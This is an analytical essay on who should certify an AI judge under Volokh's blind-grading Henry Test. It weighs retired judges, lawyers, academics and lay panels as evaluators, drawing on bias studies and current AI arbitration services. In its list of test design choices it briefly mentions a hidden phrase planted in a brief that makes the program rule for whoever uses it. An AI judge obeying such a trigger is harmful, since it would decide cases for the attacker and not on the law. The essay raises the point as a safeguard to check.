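# Who should certify an AI judge, and how to keep the evaluators independent

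## The proposed test for accepting an AI judge

An AI judge is a computer program that decides a legal dispute itself. It takes in the parties' arguments and evidence, picks a winner and issues an opinion explaining the ruling. A drafting tool may summarise the filings, find precedents or write a full first draft of the opinion, but a human judge reads the draft, changes or discards it, and is responsible for the result.

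Before a program decides cases alone, somebody has to certify it by formally finding that a specific version is good enough for a specific class of cases. This is hard to show because most contested lawsuits, unlike chess games, have no clear right result to check the program against, and two good judges can read the same file and reach different decisions.

*Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019) proposes a way to test an AI judge without an agreed set of correct rulings. Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA, would have people who know the law read opinions by the program and by human judges without knowing which is which. He would accept the program as a judge once its opinions persuade those readers at least as often as the human ones do. He meant this as a thought experiment and allowed that programs might never write persuasive legal arguments of any complexity. Programs now draft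 rulings and arbitration awards for humans to sign, so a court could try to run his test.

### How the test runs

He called it the Modified John Henry Test, or Henry Test for short, after the railroad worker of American folk song who raced a steam drill, beat it and died of the effort. It has four steps:

1. Recruit, say, ten average performers in the field. For an AI judge these are human judges of the kind the program might replace.
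2. Set the program and the ten humans the same tasks, again say ten. Here each task is a dispute to decide, with an opinion defending the result.
3. Have a panel of, say, ten experts mark all the work without knowing which contestant is the machine. These experts are the evaluators, or graders.
4. Compare the marks. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human.

The figures of ten are placeholders, and Volokh gives no statistical argument for them. He also leaves the voting rule open. It might be a majority of the panel or a supermajority, depending on how cautious the people running the test want to be.

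In the fourth step, an AI judge only has to match the person who would otherwise do the job, not the best person alive. Volokh calls this the Ordinary Schlub Criterion. John Henry's victory over the steam drill did not matter, because the railroad could not hire a whole crew of John Henrys. The standard depends on the job. A program for small contract claims competes against the judges who hear those claims, while a candidate for the US Supreme Court competes against experienced, respected appellate judges, so passing against one group is no evidence about the other.

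Volokh accepts that a test requiring only average performance will admit a machine that makes average mistakes. When he discusses courtroom interpreters, he adds that the machine's errors should be no more frequent and no more serious than human errors, since turning a denial into a confession is worse than fumbling a phrase. He doesn't apply this to the grading of opinions, but it's needed there too. Counting only how many graders an opinion persuades gives the same zero to an opinion whose reasoning is a little thin and to one that would ruin a litigant by misreading a statute.

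Under Volokh's test, how the program reaches its result does not count. He imagines two designs: Judge Hal, which applies coded legal rules, and Judge Robby, which might generate millions of opinions and screen them against precedent. If Robby's opinions persuade more often, Robby gets the job. Many critics reject this. In Axios' *Can judging be automated?*, Ian Kerr, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, objected that the process is the point of judging. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington added that a hearing before other humans is part of the dignity that justice requires. If they are right, no panel's verdict can qualify a program, and it hardly matters who sits on the panel. Volokh answers that oaths, conscience and character are means to fair and sound results, so a judge that reliably delivers those results has given us what we wanted from them. That seems a good answer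 for a dispute over a late delivery, but a weaker one for a prison sentence, where many people think the defendant is owed a human listener whatever the outcome.

### Persuasion as the measure

Volokh considers grading opinions on rationality, wisdom and compassion, but settles on persuasion, meaning whether the opinion led the evaluator to conclude that the result is legally correct. He prefers this to asking about correctness directly because lawyers disagree about what is correct, and a single lawyer will often call several outcomes defensible. Evaluators only have to report whether they now agree, without settling any theory of law. Ordinary litigation works the same way, since the side that persuades the judge wins even when nobody can prove the answer.

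He counts a grader who agreed from the first line as persuaded, so the opinion need not change anyone's mind. Lawyers often call an argument persuasive while rejecting its conclusion, but a grader who does so must mark the opinion as a failure.

The criterion can also be used to build the judge. The program writes the most persuasive opinion it can for each result open to the court, then issues the most persuasive of those opinions. A program that can write winning briefs therefore needs only one more module to become a judge, one that estimates which of its own drafts will persuade. Volokh suspects that this link between brief-writing and judging is the most controversial claim in his article, and it remains disputed whether more persuasive opinions are more likely to be legally correct.

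Volokh proposes a different test for questions of fact. To find out whether a program can tell a lying witness from an honest one, he would give it and experienced human judges recorded testimony from cases where the organisers already know the truth, for instance because decisive evidence surfaced later, and score them on accuracy. He would use persuasiveness as the measure only for questions about what the law is and how it applies to the facts.

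### What a grader would receive

An invented case shows what the marking involves. Ruiz, a caterer, hires Halden Coachworks to fit a refrigeration unit in her van for $18,000. The contract sets completion for 1 May and lets the customer cancel for "material delay". Halden's supplier ships late, so the van is not ready until 9 May. Ruiz had told Halden by email that she was catering a wedding on 8 May, and she had to rent another van for it. She cancels, tells Halden to take the unit out, and refuses to pay. Halden sues for the price. Both sides agree on these facts and dispute only whether eight days was a material delay.

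Volokh does not specify what the grader's packet should contain. A sensible packet would include the contract, the emails, the agreed facts, both parties' briefs and the leading cases. It would also include eleven opinions, ten by human judges and one by the program, in identical type and labelled A to K in random order. Suppose seven find for Ruiz, because Halden knew about the wedding, and four find for Halden, because eight days on a job of this size cost Ruiz one day's van hire. Under each opinion, the grader answers yes or no to one question: has this opinion led you to agree that its result is right under the law?

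With ten disputes, each grader reads 110 opinions. With ten graders, each contestant receives 100 answers. If the program gets 61 yeses and the human judges average 58, the program passes.

The example exposes a gap in the rules. In Volokh's contest between brief-writers, the panel reports which brief persuades it most, but in his contest between judges, he counts how often opinions persuade. A grader who thinks the delay was obviously material may find all seven opinions for Ruiz persuasive, so a yes-or-no count mostly rewards a contestant for picking the side the grader already favours, whereas a ranking rewards the best-argued opinion on that side. A program that reliably guesses the popular result and defends it adequately could win under a yes-or-no count and lose under a ranking.

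### From drafter to decider

Volokh builds up to the AI judge in stages, from courtroom interpreters to brief-writers, then to staff attorneys who draft an opinion as the judge instructs, then to staff attorneys who recommend the result. He calls the last step the AI Promotion. If human judges find that the program's drafts almost never need revising, and the program also passes a Henry Test against human judges, he would let it decide cases. Law firms do the same with associates: partners check each piece of work for years, then make one overall judgment and stop checking. Volokh describes this as a switch from retail to wholesale evaluation. He thinks it would take constitutional amendments in most American courts. Besides lowering costs, he argues, it would remove the risk that a human who edits every draft puts human prejudice back in.

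In late 2026, American courts are still using AI to help judges prepare rulings. The Los Angeles Superior Court has given a small group of judges a system called Learned Hand, which summarises filings, organises evidence and drafts rulings in civil cases, the legal news site Sud.ua reported in *Суд в США тестирует ИИ для подготовки судебных решений по гражданским делам*. The presiding judge, Sergio Tapia II, said the tool would not replace judicial decision-making. The law professor Harry Surden told a Stanford conference that more than 60 percent of federal judges have used AI at least once in their work, according to *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026). The National Center for State Courts has also built a practice environment where judges can try tools before using them in court, but that is far from having a panel certify an AI to decide cases.

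No American court appears to let a program decide a case alone, but one litigant sued a Nevada state judge for allegedly doing so in practice. According to Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*, a federal judge dismissed the lawsuit in August 2026 because judges are immune from such claims, without deciding whether the allegation was true or the conduct lawful.

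Private arbitration has gone further, as Volokh predicted, because the parties choose their decider by contract. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced a program for two-party construction disputes where both sides opt in. Such cases involve at most $25,000, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *2026 Intl Arbitration Trends*. The AI drafts an award, which a human arbitrator revises if necessary and issues. The association trained the AI on more than 1,500 past awards and refined it with arbitrators and construction attorneys, according to National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026). The announcement describes testing and validation but mentions no blind contest with human arbitrators and no outside panel, so the association itself judged whether the service it sells was ready.

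That arrangement relies mainly on the human arbitrator's signature, and outsiders cannot tell how much review the signature reflects. When Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* described the newly announced service, the association had not yet published any firm guidance on how closely the arbitrator must review the draft. An arbitrator who signs nearly every draft has in effect made the program the arbitrator without testing it.

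Two products come closer to a program deciding by itself. The same association's Resolution Simulator produces a simulated, non-binding decision from one party's submissions. The start-up Arbitrus.ai comes closer still. LawNext's *Legal Tech Startup to Launch AI Powered Arbitration Service Promising Reduced Costs* (2025) reported the start-up's plan to run AI arbitrations of private disputes under the Federal Arbitration Act, the 1925 statute that makes arbitration awards enforceable in court. The founders promised lower costs and more consistent results than human arbitrators. The parties would accept the AI by agreeing to arbitrate, and no panel would certify it.

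It is doubtful that a court would enforce such an award. Evans concludes in *The Silicon Arbiter* (2026) that the Act as written does not allow it. A California statute that takes effect in January 2027 bars arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI, according to Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026). The firm also notes that a Quebec court annulled an award because the arbitrator had delegated the decision to AI.

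Consent could also work inside the courts. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat suggests letting parties in minor cases agree to an AI judge, with an appeal to a human one, and says he would have taken his own traffic ticket to a "judge-bot". With an appeal available, the program needs less proof in advance. Promoting AI to judge, as Volokh proposes, removes the human from the individual case, which leaves the test as nearly the only safeguard.

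### Why the choice of evaluators decides the result

Volokh concedes that graders have hidden biases and fall for fallacies. He writes in a footnote that, without an objective metric, all we can do is "select evaluators whom we trust" and see who persuades them. He adds that we have the same problem when we choose human judges. That is fair, but it means that trust in the program depends mostly on trust in the people who grade it.

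The result depends on the evaluators because Volokh defines P(o) as persuasiveness to a particular evaluating body, so it has no value until someone names that body. He also expects rival programs to win different Henry Tests depending on who the evaluators are. Suppose half the graders in the van dispute were replaced with lawyers who read cancellation clauses narrowly, and most of those lawyers voted against the program's opinion for Ruiz. If the program leans the same way in several of the other disputes, its score might fall from 61 to 52. The human average might slip only from 58 to 56, because the ten judges leaned in both directions and their losses and gains largely cancel. The program would then fail with the same opinions that passed before.

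Evaluators also pass on their own blind spots. Volokh admits this about rulings that depend on predictions, such as whether a new legal rule would do more harm than good, because a program can win by making forecasts that sound right to people who forecast badly. A poor appointment puts a bad judge in one courtroom, but a certified program might hear most of a jurisdiction's cases, and a panel's mistake would recur in all of them until the next test.

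Trust in the evaluators therefore depends on a set of choices that Volokh settles only in part:

- Who sits on the panel. He usually has retired judges in mind, though for the highest courts he also considers elected politicians, or experts whom voters choose.
- How many graders and disputes the test needs, and what result counts as a pass.
- How to hide the machine's authorship. He requires blind marking but does not say how to disguise a program's prose.
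- Which disputes go into the test, and who picks them.
- Who appoints the graders and pays them. For brief-writing software he expects the developer to fund the test, with the graders on a flat fee paid up front.
- Who looks for the faults that a reader of finished opinions would never notice, such as a hidden phrase in a brief that makes the program rule for whoever uses it. Volokh makes protection against hacking a separate condition of acceptance, and the panel cannot check it by reading.
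- When to test again. He suggests every three years.

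## Judges, practitioners and academics as evaluators

Volokh usually has retired judges in mind as evaluators, and for the highest courts he would consider former lawyers, legally trained legislators and academics. All of them know the law, but a grader needs the more specific ability to tell a sound opinion from one that is only well written.

The dispute over the catering van shows the difference. Suppose one judge finds for Halden in four graceful pages. She relies on a leading case for the rule that a week's delay is not material, although the customer in that case had never mentioned a deadline, and she leaves out Ruiz's email about the wedding. Another judge also finds for Halden, in clumsy prose. He quotes the email, concedes that it hurts Halden, and explains why the cost of one day's van hire still does not justify refusing an $18,000 unit. A competent grader ranks the second opinion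 above the first, even if she would have ruled for Ruiz herself. To do this, she has to read the leading case, compare its facts with the file, and notice that the first opinion omits the email. The omission is hard to notice because a reader who trusts the prose has no reason to look for it.

Evaluators could usefully check how an AI judge treats the losing side's best point. Volokh says that software built to write briefs would need adjusting before it could write opinions, since an opinion should give counterarguments more room and dismiss them less quickly.

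Competence and neutrality are separate qualities. A grader who knows contract law thoroughly can still favour builders over their customers, and a fair-minded one can be misled by a confident tone.

Volokh picks his graders by their careers and never proposes to test them. Yet he calls credentials such as years on the bench "weak proxies" for quality when governments promote human judges, and he suggests in a footnote that it might be better to test those candidates too. Organisers could test graders in a short qualifying round. Each candidate would read pairs of opinions on the same dispute, one polished but with a planted error, such as a misdescribed precedent, and the other plain and correct. The organisers would seat only the candidates who reliably prefer the correct opinion, whatever their seniority.

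### The argument for retired judges

Volokh argues that retired judges would make good evaluators because they have spent decades resisting manipulation by trained persuaders. He expects them to be good at recognising arguments that make legal sense and at rejecting improper appeals to emotion. This is his answer to the worry that evaluators could be swayed by rhetoric. He quotes Cicero's warning that eloquence without wisdom does harm, and he accepts that people can persuade others against their better judgment. But he suggests that if retired judges accept an opinion's reasoning, no one could reasonably want more from it.

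His other remarks suggest he also assumes that a retired judge has no career left to protect. He worries that sitting judges may want to please voters, or a President who could promote them.

Judges do have decades of experience, but they gained it in courtrooms with a trained persuader on each side. When the buyer's lawyer overstates a case, the seller's lawyer points it out. Panel members receive the parties' briefs, but no reply to any of the eleven opinions. Judges also get patchy feedback. An appeals court may tell a judge that she got the law wrong, but nobody tells her that a clever brief fooled her in a case the loser could not afford to appeal. Volokh offers no evidence that retired judges resist manipulation better than other lawyers do, and says only that they will "likely be pretty good" at it.

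Retired judges may still have a career interest in the result. Many retired American judges work as private arbitrators and mediators, and companies already sell AI arbitration for small commercial disputes. A retired judge who certifies a program for contract claims may therefore be certifying a competitor. Others may be reluctant to pass a program out of loyalty to the bench, since a pass amounts to a finding that a machine does the job as well as their average colleague. A judge who retired ten years ago may also mark an opinion down for following a statute that changed after she left.

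Volokh himself supplies evidence against the remaining premise, about legal sense and emotion. In a footnote on whether human judges follow rules, he cites Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie's *Heart Versus Head* (2015) as evidence that emotional reactions to litigants often materially influence judges' decisions, even in ways the legal rules would not allow. A panel that reads papers and never meets the parties avoids some of this influence because it isn't exposed to their looks or charm, but the facts of a case can still make a reader pity one side.

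### Judges, lawyers and political bias

The best evidence in favour of experienced lawyers as graders concerns political bias. In *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?* (2016), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues asked 253 sitting state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public to decide two legal problems as a judge would. Each problem depended on an ambiguous statute and had two versions, which differed only in whom the ruling would help or hurt. Half the subjects got each version. Everyone then answered four questions about their values, such as whether wealth should be more equal. The answers placed them on two scales, from hierarchical to egalitarian and from individualist to communitarian.

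In the first problem, a statute forbade depositing junk or other debris in a wildlife preserve. The defendants had left 400 refillable ten-gallon water dispensers in the desert on the Mexican border. One version described the defendants as aid workers leaving water for people entering the country illegally, the other as construction workers who meant to drink the water while building a border fence. Kahan and colleagues think that who left a dispenser has no bearing on whether it is junk. The table gives their figures for the share of the public and of the lawyers who found a violation.

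| Subjects | Aid workers | Construction workers |
|---|---|---|
| Public, hierarchical individualists | 77% | 41% |
| Public, egalitarian communitarians | 52% | 74% |
| Lawyers, hierarchical individualists | 40% | 33% |
| Lawyers, egalitarian communitarians | 33% | 25% |

Members of the public tended to rule against whichever defendants their values inclined them to dislike, but the lawyers did not. Among the lawyers, hierarchical individualists found a violation slightly more often, but by about the same margin in both versions, so swapping the defendants made little difference. Differences among the judges were also small and did not fit the pattern political bias would produce. Clear majorities of both judges and lawyers found no violation in either version.

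The second problem concerned a police officer who leaked confidential information to a family-planning centre and claimed not to know that the law forbade it. When the centre offered abortion services, the two opposed groups among the public found a violation at nearly the same rate, 52 and 53 percent. When the centre was religious and counselled women on alternatives to abortion, 60 percent of egalitarian individualists found a violation, but only 39 percent of hierarchical communitarians did. Most judges and lawyers held the officer liable in both versions.

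The law students showed nearly as much cultural bias as the public, which is a drawback of using students to fill a panel cheaply. The result suggests that protection against this bias develops late, with experience.

Kahan and colleagues attribute the result to what the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called situation sense, the ability to recognise the features of a case that matter legally, which lawyers develop through years of training and practice. Reasoning ability alone would not have the same effect, because people who reason more carefully tend to be more polarised on contested public issues. The researchers had also considered that only judges might resist, since they practise neutrality daily, but the lawyers resisted too. On this evidence, a retired judge has no advantage over an experienced practitioner.

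These results may carry over only partly to a panel marking opinions, because the subjects decided short problems themselves and did not grade anyone's reasoning. The judges were also volunteers, most of them recruited at judicial conferences. The researchers chose problems in which politics had no legitimate part to play. In an earlier study they cite, by Redding and Reppucci, judges' politics did not affect their rulings on evidence but did affect their rulings on whether the death penalty was constitutional, a question where values are part of the law. A panel of judges may therefore be trustworthy on problems like those the researchers chose, but much less so on questions like the death penalty.

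The protection was also limited to legal questions. The same judges split along cultural lines on the dangers of climate change and marijuana legalisation, as the public did. That hardly matters for a small contract claim, but Volokh also wants panels to approve programs for appellate courts, where an opinion often depends on a forecast, such as whether a new rule on drug searches would make streets safer. Judging by this experiment, a panel of eminent judges would be about as partisan as the public on such forecasts.

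The same theory also bears on how the panel should mark. Kahan and colleagues expect a judge who disagrees with a colleague's ruling to be able to recognise that the colleague decided it validly, on grounds the law treats as relevant. A grader needs something close to that ability, but Volokh's persuasion question makes no use of it. The organisers could also ask graders whether the judge decided on proper grounds, regardless of whether they agree with the decision. I would keep the persuasion question as well, since a program could score well on the second question with respectable but wrong decisions. From a gap between the two answers, the organisers could tell whether graders were marking the reasoning or the result.

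### Practitioners

Practitioners read opinions to tell clients what to do next. A lawyer who drafts contracts for coachbuilders would read the van opinions to find out whether a client must now treat every date a customer mentions in an email as a deadline. An opinion's account of this one dispute can persuade a retired judge and still leave that lawyer without an answer. Practitioners also stand in for part of an opinion's audience. Volokh points out that judges write to persuade the parties and the public, their colleagues on the same court, and the court above. Trial judges in Pennsylvania end their opinions by saying that the higher court should affirm. Retired judges can stand in for colleagues and the court above, but a lawyer who has to explain a defeat to a client is a better stand-in for the parties.

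Practitioners' most obvious bias comes from their clients. A lawyer who has acted for insurers for twenty years has learned to find their arguments natural, and may favour them when marking without being dishonest. Organisers can balance this bias fairly easily, for example by including both lawyers who act for tenants and lawyers who act for landlords.

A panel of practitioners can't balance out an interest that the whole profession shares. Volokh expects lawyers to resist brief-writing software because it threatens their jobs, and he notes that they have considerable power to suppress competition through the state bars. An AI judge may threaten them more. He argues that a program able to read the evidence and the law for itself might gain little from lawyers' briefs, which could make brief-writers, human or machine, unnecessary. A practising litigator on the panel would then have a personal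 stake in the vote. Blind marking reduces this risk, but a grader could still mark down an opinion he believes the machine wrote. Choosing only retired practitioners removes the direct stake but brings back the problem of out-of-date knowledge.

Lawyers already rate judges in the United States, but two studies raise doubts about how fair and informative their ratings are. Rebecca Gill, Sylvia Lazos and Mallory Waters (2011), in *Are Judicial Performance Evaluations Fair to Women and Minorities?*, found that lawyers in Clark County, Nevada, rated women and minority judges lower than white men, other things being equal. Maya Sen (2014), in *How Judicial Qualification Ratings May Disadvantage Minority and Female Candidates*, found that the American Bar Association, the largest national lawyers' organisation, gave minority and female nominees for federal judgeships lower ratings than other nominees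 of similar education, experience and party. The ratings also failed to predict how often higher courts would reverse the judges.

Those lawyers were rating people whose names they knew, so a panel that marks unsigned opinions should be less biased. But if the graders learn the names, their bias helps the program. Suppose the ten human judges include four women, and graders who recognise their work mark them down. The human average falls, and the program passes by meeting a lower standard. Organisers therefore need to hide the human judges' identities as carefully as the machine's.

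### Academics

Law professors have practice at a similar task. Grading 110 opinions on ten disputes is much like marking exams, where dozens of people answer the same problem and the marker has to compare their answers. American law schools commonly hide students' names from the marker. Professors are also used to giving high marks to a well-argued answer whose conclusion they reject, which judges rarely have to do because they must pick a winner. But practice doesn't guarantee quality. University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* describes exam marking as time-consuming, mentally demanding and full of worries about fairness and consistency.

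Academics also have the advantages of time, theory and distance. A professor can spend an afternoon checking whether an opinion's reading of a precedent fits the rest of the doctrine. She has no clients whose cases depend on the result and, unless she has been a judge, no former colleagues among the ten human judges.

Academics' grounding in theory also brings the strongest bias. Volokh accepts that whether an opinion persuades depends on the reader's view of legal method, for instance whether a judge should follow a statute's words or its purpose. Practitioners have such views too, but professors publish theirs and build reputations on them. A scholar who has argued in three articles that courts should read cancellation clauses narrowly will already have a view on the van dispute. In another context, Volokh jokes about a philosophy department of Kantians looking for the best way to hire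 more Kantians. A panel of professors from one school of thought would likewise choose an AI judge that shared its views. Organisers can at least ask professors to declare their published positions, which is harder with a practitioner who has never written any down.

Professors' distance from the courts can also be a weakness, because one who has never run a courtroom may not notice that an opinion orders something no court could supervise. Professors have a stake in the profession's future too, because law schools depend on students who expect to find work as lawyers. Kahan and colleagues credit lawyers' resistance to political bias to a combination of training and experience, but they did not test professors, many of whom have a great deal of training and little experience in practice.

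### "Judge AI": a program that follows the rules too well

Would retired judges and professors give the same mark to an AI judge that follows precedent more closely than human judges do?

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that later models have long overtaken, on a simulated appeal in an international war-crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case had four versions, which varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Someone who simply follows the law should respond to the precedent and ignore the sympathy.

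GPT-4o responded strongly to the precedent and ignored the sympathetic portrayal of the defendant, as had a group of students in the same experiment. The federal judges were swayed by the portrayal but not by the precedent. Posner and Saran tried rewording their instructions to make the model decide more like the judges, without success. They call it a formalist judge, meaning one who applies the rules as they stand and disregards whatever the rules leave out.

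The model followed the law more accurately than the judges, but Posner and Saran caution that it did so like students whom most people would consider unqualified to be judges. A Washington Post columnist, quoted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, described the choice as between the "manifest fallibility" of human judges and their "superior wisdom", and wondered whether the two might be the same.

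The original experiment makes the grading problem worse. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn found that judges upheld one defendant's conviction roughly 45 percentage points more often than the other's. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but did not mention the defendants' characteristics. A panel reading them would have seen respectable legal argument and no sign of what had influenced the decision. Spamann and Klöhn also asked law professors to predict the outcome, and the professors expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant.

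Nobody in these experiments marked the opinions, so how a panel would have scored them is a guess. An invented example shows what could happen. A test has ten disputes and ten graders. In six disputes, precedent and sympathy favour the same side, and everyone rules for it. In the other four they conflict. The program always follows precedent, and the human judges follow sympathy three times out of four. Each grader says yes to 70 percent of opinions that reach the result he leans towards and to 30 percent of the rest. Out of 100 answers, the program and the average human judge would then score as follows:

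| Panel | Program | Average human judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ten graders who lean towards sympathy | 54 | 66 |
| Ten graders who lean towards precedent | 70 | 58 |

If retired judges resemble the 31 federal judges, they would fail the program. It is much less certain that professors would pass it, because their predictions show what they thought judges do, which may differ from how the professors themselves would rule. Some professors are formalists, but others are realists, who think that judges respond to facts outside the rules and often should. The realists might agree with the judges.

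Volokh's answer is that the organisers can ask the panel about whatever they want to maximise, including compassion, and that an emotional appeal counts as legitimate persuasion if the legal culture accepts it. But somebody still has to decide whether sympathy for this defendant was legitimate, and he gives that decision to retired judges, whose own sympathy is in question. Judges' practice suggests that it was not legitimate. If they thought the defendant's appealing character was a proper ground for the decision, one would expect at least some of them to have written it down.

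Posner himself mostly sides with the human judges. In a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he argued that language models are unlikely to replace them soon. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Posner and Saran had the AI model Claude draft and then lightly edited, concludes that AI should support human judgment rather than try to replicate it. That position is reasonable if the judges were responding to something that mattered morally, but the other, unsympathetic defendant faced the same law and did much worse.

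An organiser can find out beforehand which kind of panel she has. Volokh suggests testing a program for prejudice by changing a witness's demographic attributes and checking whether the result changes. He says this can't reliably be done with human judges, who would remember the first version. Both experiments avoid that problem by giving different versions to different people. Organisers could do the same with a large pool of candidate graders. Half would mark an opinion about a likeable defendant, and the other half would mark the same opinion about an unpleasant one. If the marks differ, sympathy is affecting the grading.

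### What a mixed panel gains and loses

One way to balance the professions is to choose evaluators from all three. This helps where their mistakes differ. A practitioner may catch a rule nobody could follow, a professor may catch a misread precedent, and a judge may catch an order no court could enforce. Clients' interests, academic schools of thought and loyalty to the bench also conflict, so no single one of them controls the result.

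Mixing helps less with the question "Judge AI" raises. In the invented example, a panel of five graders who lean towards sympathy and five who lean towards precedent gives the program and the average human judge 62 each, and a tie is a pass under Volokh's rule. If one grader from the precedent side is replaced with one from the sympathy side, the program loses by about 60 to 63, so whoever allots the seats decides whether it becomes a judge. Averaging the two camps also hides their disagreement about what a judge should do, which is what a legislature would most want to know before relying on the certificate. Publishing each profession's marks separately would at least show the disagreement, though those figures would be rough with only three or four graders from each profession.

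A mixed panel also does not correct the biases its members share. Judges, practitioners and professors all belong to a profession that the program might shrink, and they have had much the same training. That training kept the judges and lawyers in the water-dispenser problem focused on the statute, but it may also lead all three groups to overlook things lawyers seldom look for, such as whether Ruiz could tell from the opinion why she had lost.

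## Lay panels and litigants as evaluators

Ruiz, the caterer in the van dispute, has a claim to grade an AI judge's opinions that no retired judge can make, because the program could order her to pay $18,000 if a court adopts it. Her claim rests on standing, which here means a right to take part in the grading because one must live under the decisions. (Lawyers also use the word for the right to bring a lawsuit.) She can have standing without knowing any contract law. A law professor in another country might be an expert grader but have no standing, because no such ruling could ever bind him.

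People without legal training have a claim to evaluate an AI judge because any of them might one day come before it. Litigants have more at stake and know more about the facts of their cases, but their stake also makes their evaluations harder to trust.

### The argument from standing

The argument for including lay people and litigants as evaluators is that people bound by a judge's rulings should have some say in who the judge is. Certification decides this for an AI judge, so the people bound by its rulings should help evaluate it.

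Few would dispute that the public should have some say in choosing judges. Many American states elect them, and elsewhere elected politicians often help choose them. Public opinion also matters for compliance. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) cites research showing that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair. If a court installs an AI judge that the public thinks is unfair, fewer people may comply with its orders. But this only justifies finding out what the public thinks, which a survey could do. It doesn't give anyone a right to a seat among the evaluators.

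Only the certification test examines the program that will hear people's cases. A critic could say that voters already have a say through the legislature, and Volokh wants supermajority support for any constitutional amendment that allows AI judges. But people who vote for an amendment approve the idea of AI judges, possibly years before anyone builds the program.

The argument for lay evaluators is weakest where it moves from giving people a say to making them graders. Airline passengers trust pilots with their lives but do not grade pilots' exams. People could instead have a say by helping to choose the test cases or by holding a veto. The best reply is that some legal questions have no answer apart from what ordinary people consider reasonable. Whether an eight-day delay is "material", for example, depends partly on what customers and tradespeople expect of each other, whereas a pilot's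 ability to land in a crosswind doesn't depend on passengers' opinions. The case for lay graders is therefore strong where the law uses a broad standard and weak where the question is technical, such as whether a party filed a notice on time.

The closest existing institution to a lay grading panel is the jury. Courts let ordinary people with no legal training decide whether a defendant goes to prison, and American courts often leave questions like the one in the van dispute to a jury. But a judge explains the law to jurors, lawyers on each side challenge the other's case, and the jurors discuss it before they decide. A grading panel has none of this unless the organisers provide it. Lay graders would need at least a neutral explanation of the law and both parties' briefs.

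Courts also remove jurors who have an interest in the case. Neither Ruiz nor the owner of Halden could sit on the jury in their own dispute, so the jury is a model for a panel of strangers drawn by lot, not for a panel of litigants. Litigants fit better as witnesses. Ruiz knows that she sent the email about the wedding and notices at once when an opinion leaves it out. An organiser can collect that information without giving her a vote on whether the program passes.

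### How lay people rate an AI judge

Lay graders might mark a program down simply for being a machine. Chen and colleagues measured this reaction in two experiments. In September 2020 they gave 1,710 Americans a short story in which a man called John Smith was denied a refund for a $2,500 camera that he said had a smudged lens, bail on a drug charge, or a light sentence for a robbery in which a bank teller died of a heart attack. The stories also varied in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John got a hearing, and whether outsiders could work out how the decider had weighed each factor. Each participant read one story and rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. In March 2021 the researchers repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail story.

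| Change in the story | Effect on fairness rating, 2020 | Effect on fairness rating, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| John gets a hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| Outsiders can follow the decision process | +0.305 | +0.295 |

A hearing and an understandable process raised fairness ratings about as much for the algorithm as for the human judge. Together they made up for the lower ratings that came with using an algorithm. In the second experiment, participants rated an algorithm that offered both as no less fair than a human judge who offered neither.

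The researchers then estimated where the gap came from. Beliefs about the decider's accuracy accounted for about 29 percent of it, beliefs about thoroughness for 27 percent, the feeling that the judge understood John's side for 12 percent, and John's chance to speak for only 2 percent. The researchers warn that these shares depend on strong assumptions that nobody can check. The bail story said that both the human and the algorithm could predict John's behaviour very accurately, yet participants who read that an algorithm decided seem to have trusted it less. A lay panel that knew which opinions the machine wrote might do the same, so lay graders need blinding at least as much as judges do.

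Onlookers also seem to care about who loses. When a human decided, participants gave the refund story an average of about 3.6, the bail story 4.6 and the sentencing story 5.0. Those differences are two or three times the size of the penalty for using an algorithm. Participants may have felt more sympathy for a buyer stuck with a bad camera than for an armed robber, or they may have disliked the purchase terms, which forced the buyer into arbitration. If sympathy is the explanation, lay graders will favour whichever program rules for likeable people.

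These participants rated a description of a procedure, and none of them read a judicial opinion. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how well lay people would evaluate a judge's reasoning.

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution about public approval. Its two experiments, with 7,651 participants, compared a human, an algorithm, and a human who reviews an algorithm's recommendation and makes the final decision. The mixed arrangement narrowed the gap in perceived fairness even when the human hardly scrutinised the recommendation, but closed it completely only in some groups, including White and conservative participants. One reading is that people reasonably want a person to take responsibility. But if the public is as satisfied when a person merely signs off as when a person reviews carefully,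 a court cannot infer from public approval whether anyone is checking the program's work.

### Fluent prose and confident claims

The main doubt about lay people's competence is that they may reward good writing. Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues tested something close to this with legal advice in *Objection Overruled!* (2024). Three British lawyers and ChatGPT-4o answered the same 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, and members of the public rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each answer. In the first experiment, 50 people who did not know the source of each answer gave ChatGPT's advice an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. Another 50 who saw the source rated the two about equally, at 7.42 and 7.30. In a repeat of the unlabelled version with 78 new participants, ChatGPT again scored higher, by 7.08 to 6.82.

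The preference is small, about half a point at most, and three lawyers working unpaid are a small sample of the profession. The researchers asked about confidence, so the ratings do not show which advice was better. In one example, a homeowner says the council has rejected a metal fence and insists on plain timber. ChatGPT-4o advised complying with the council and listed statutory sections in support. The lawyer answered that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, and that the rules restrict its material or colour only in special cases such as conservation areas, which suggests that the council may have no power to insist. Both answers read smoothly, and a lay reader who doesn't look up the planning rules has no way to tell which is better.

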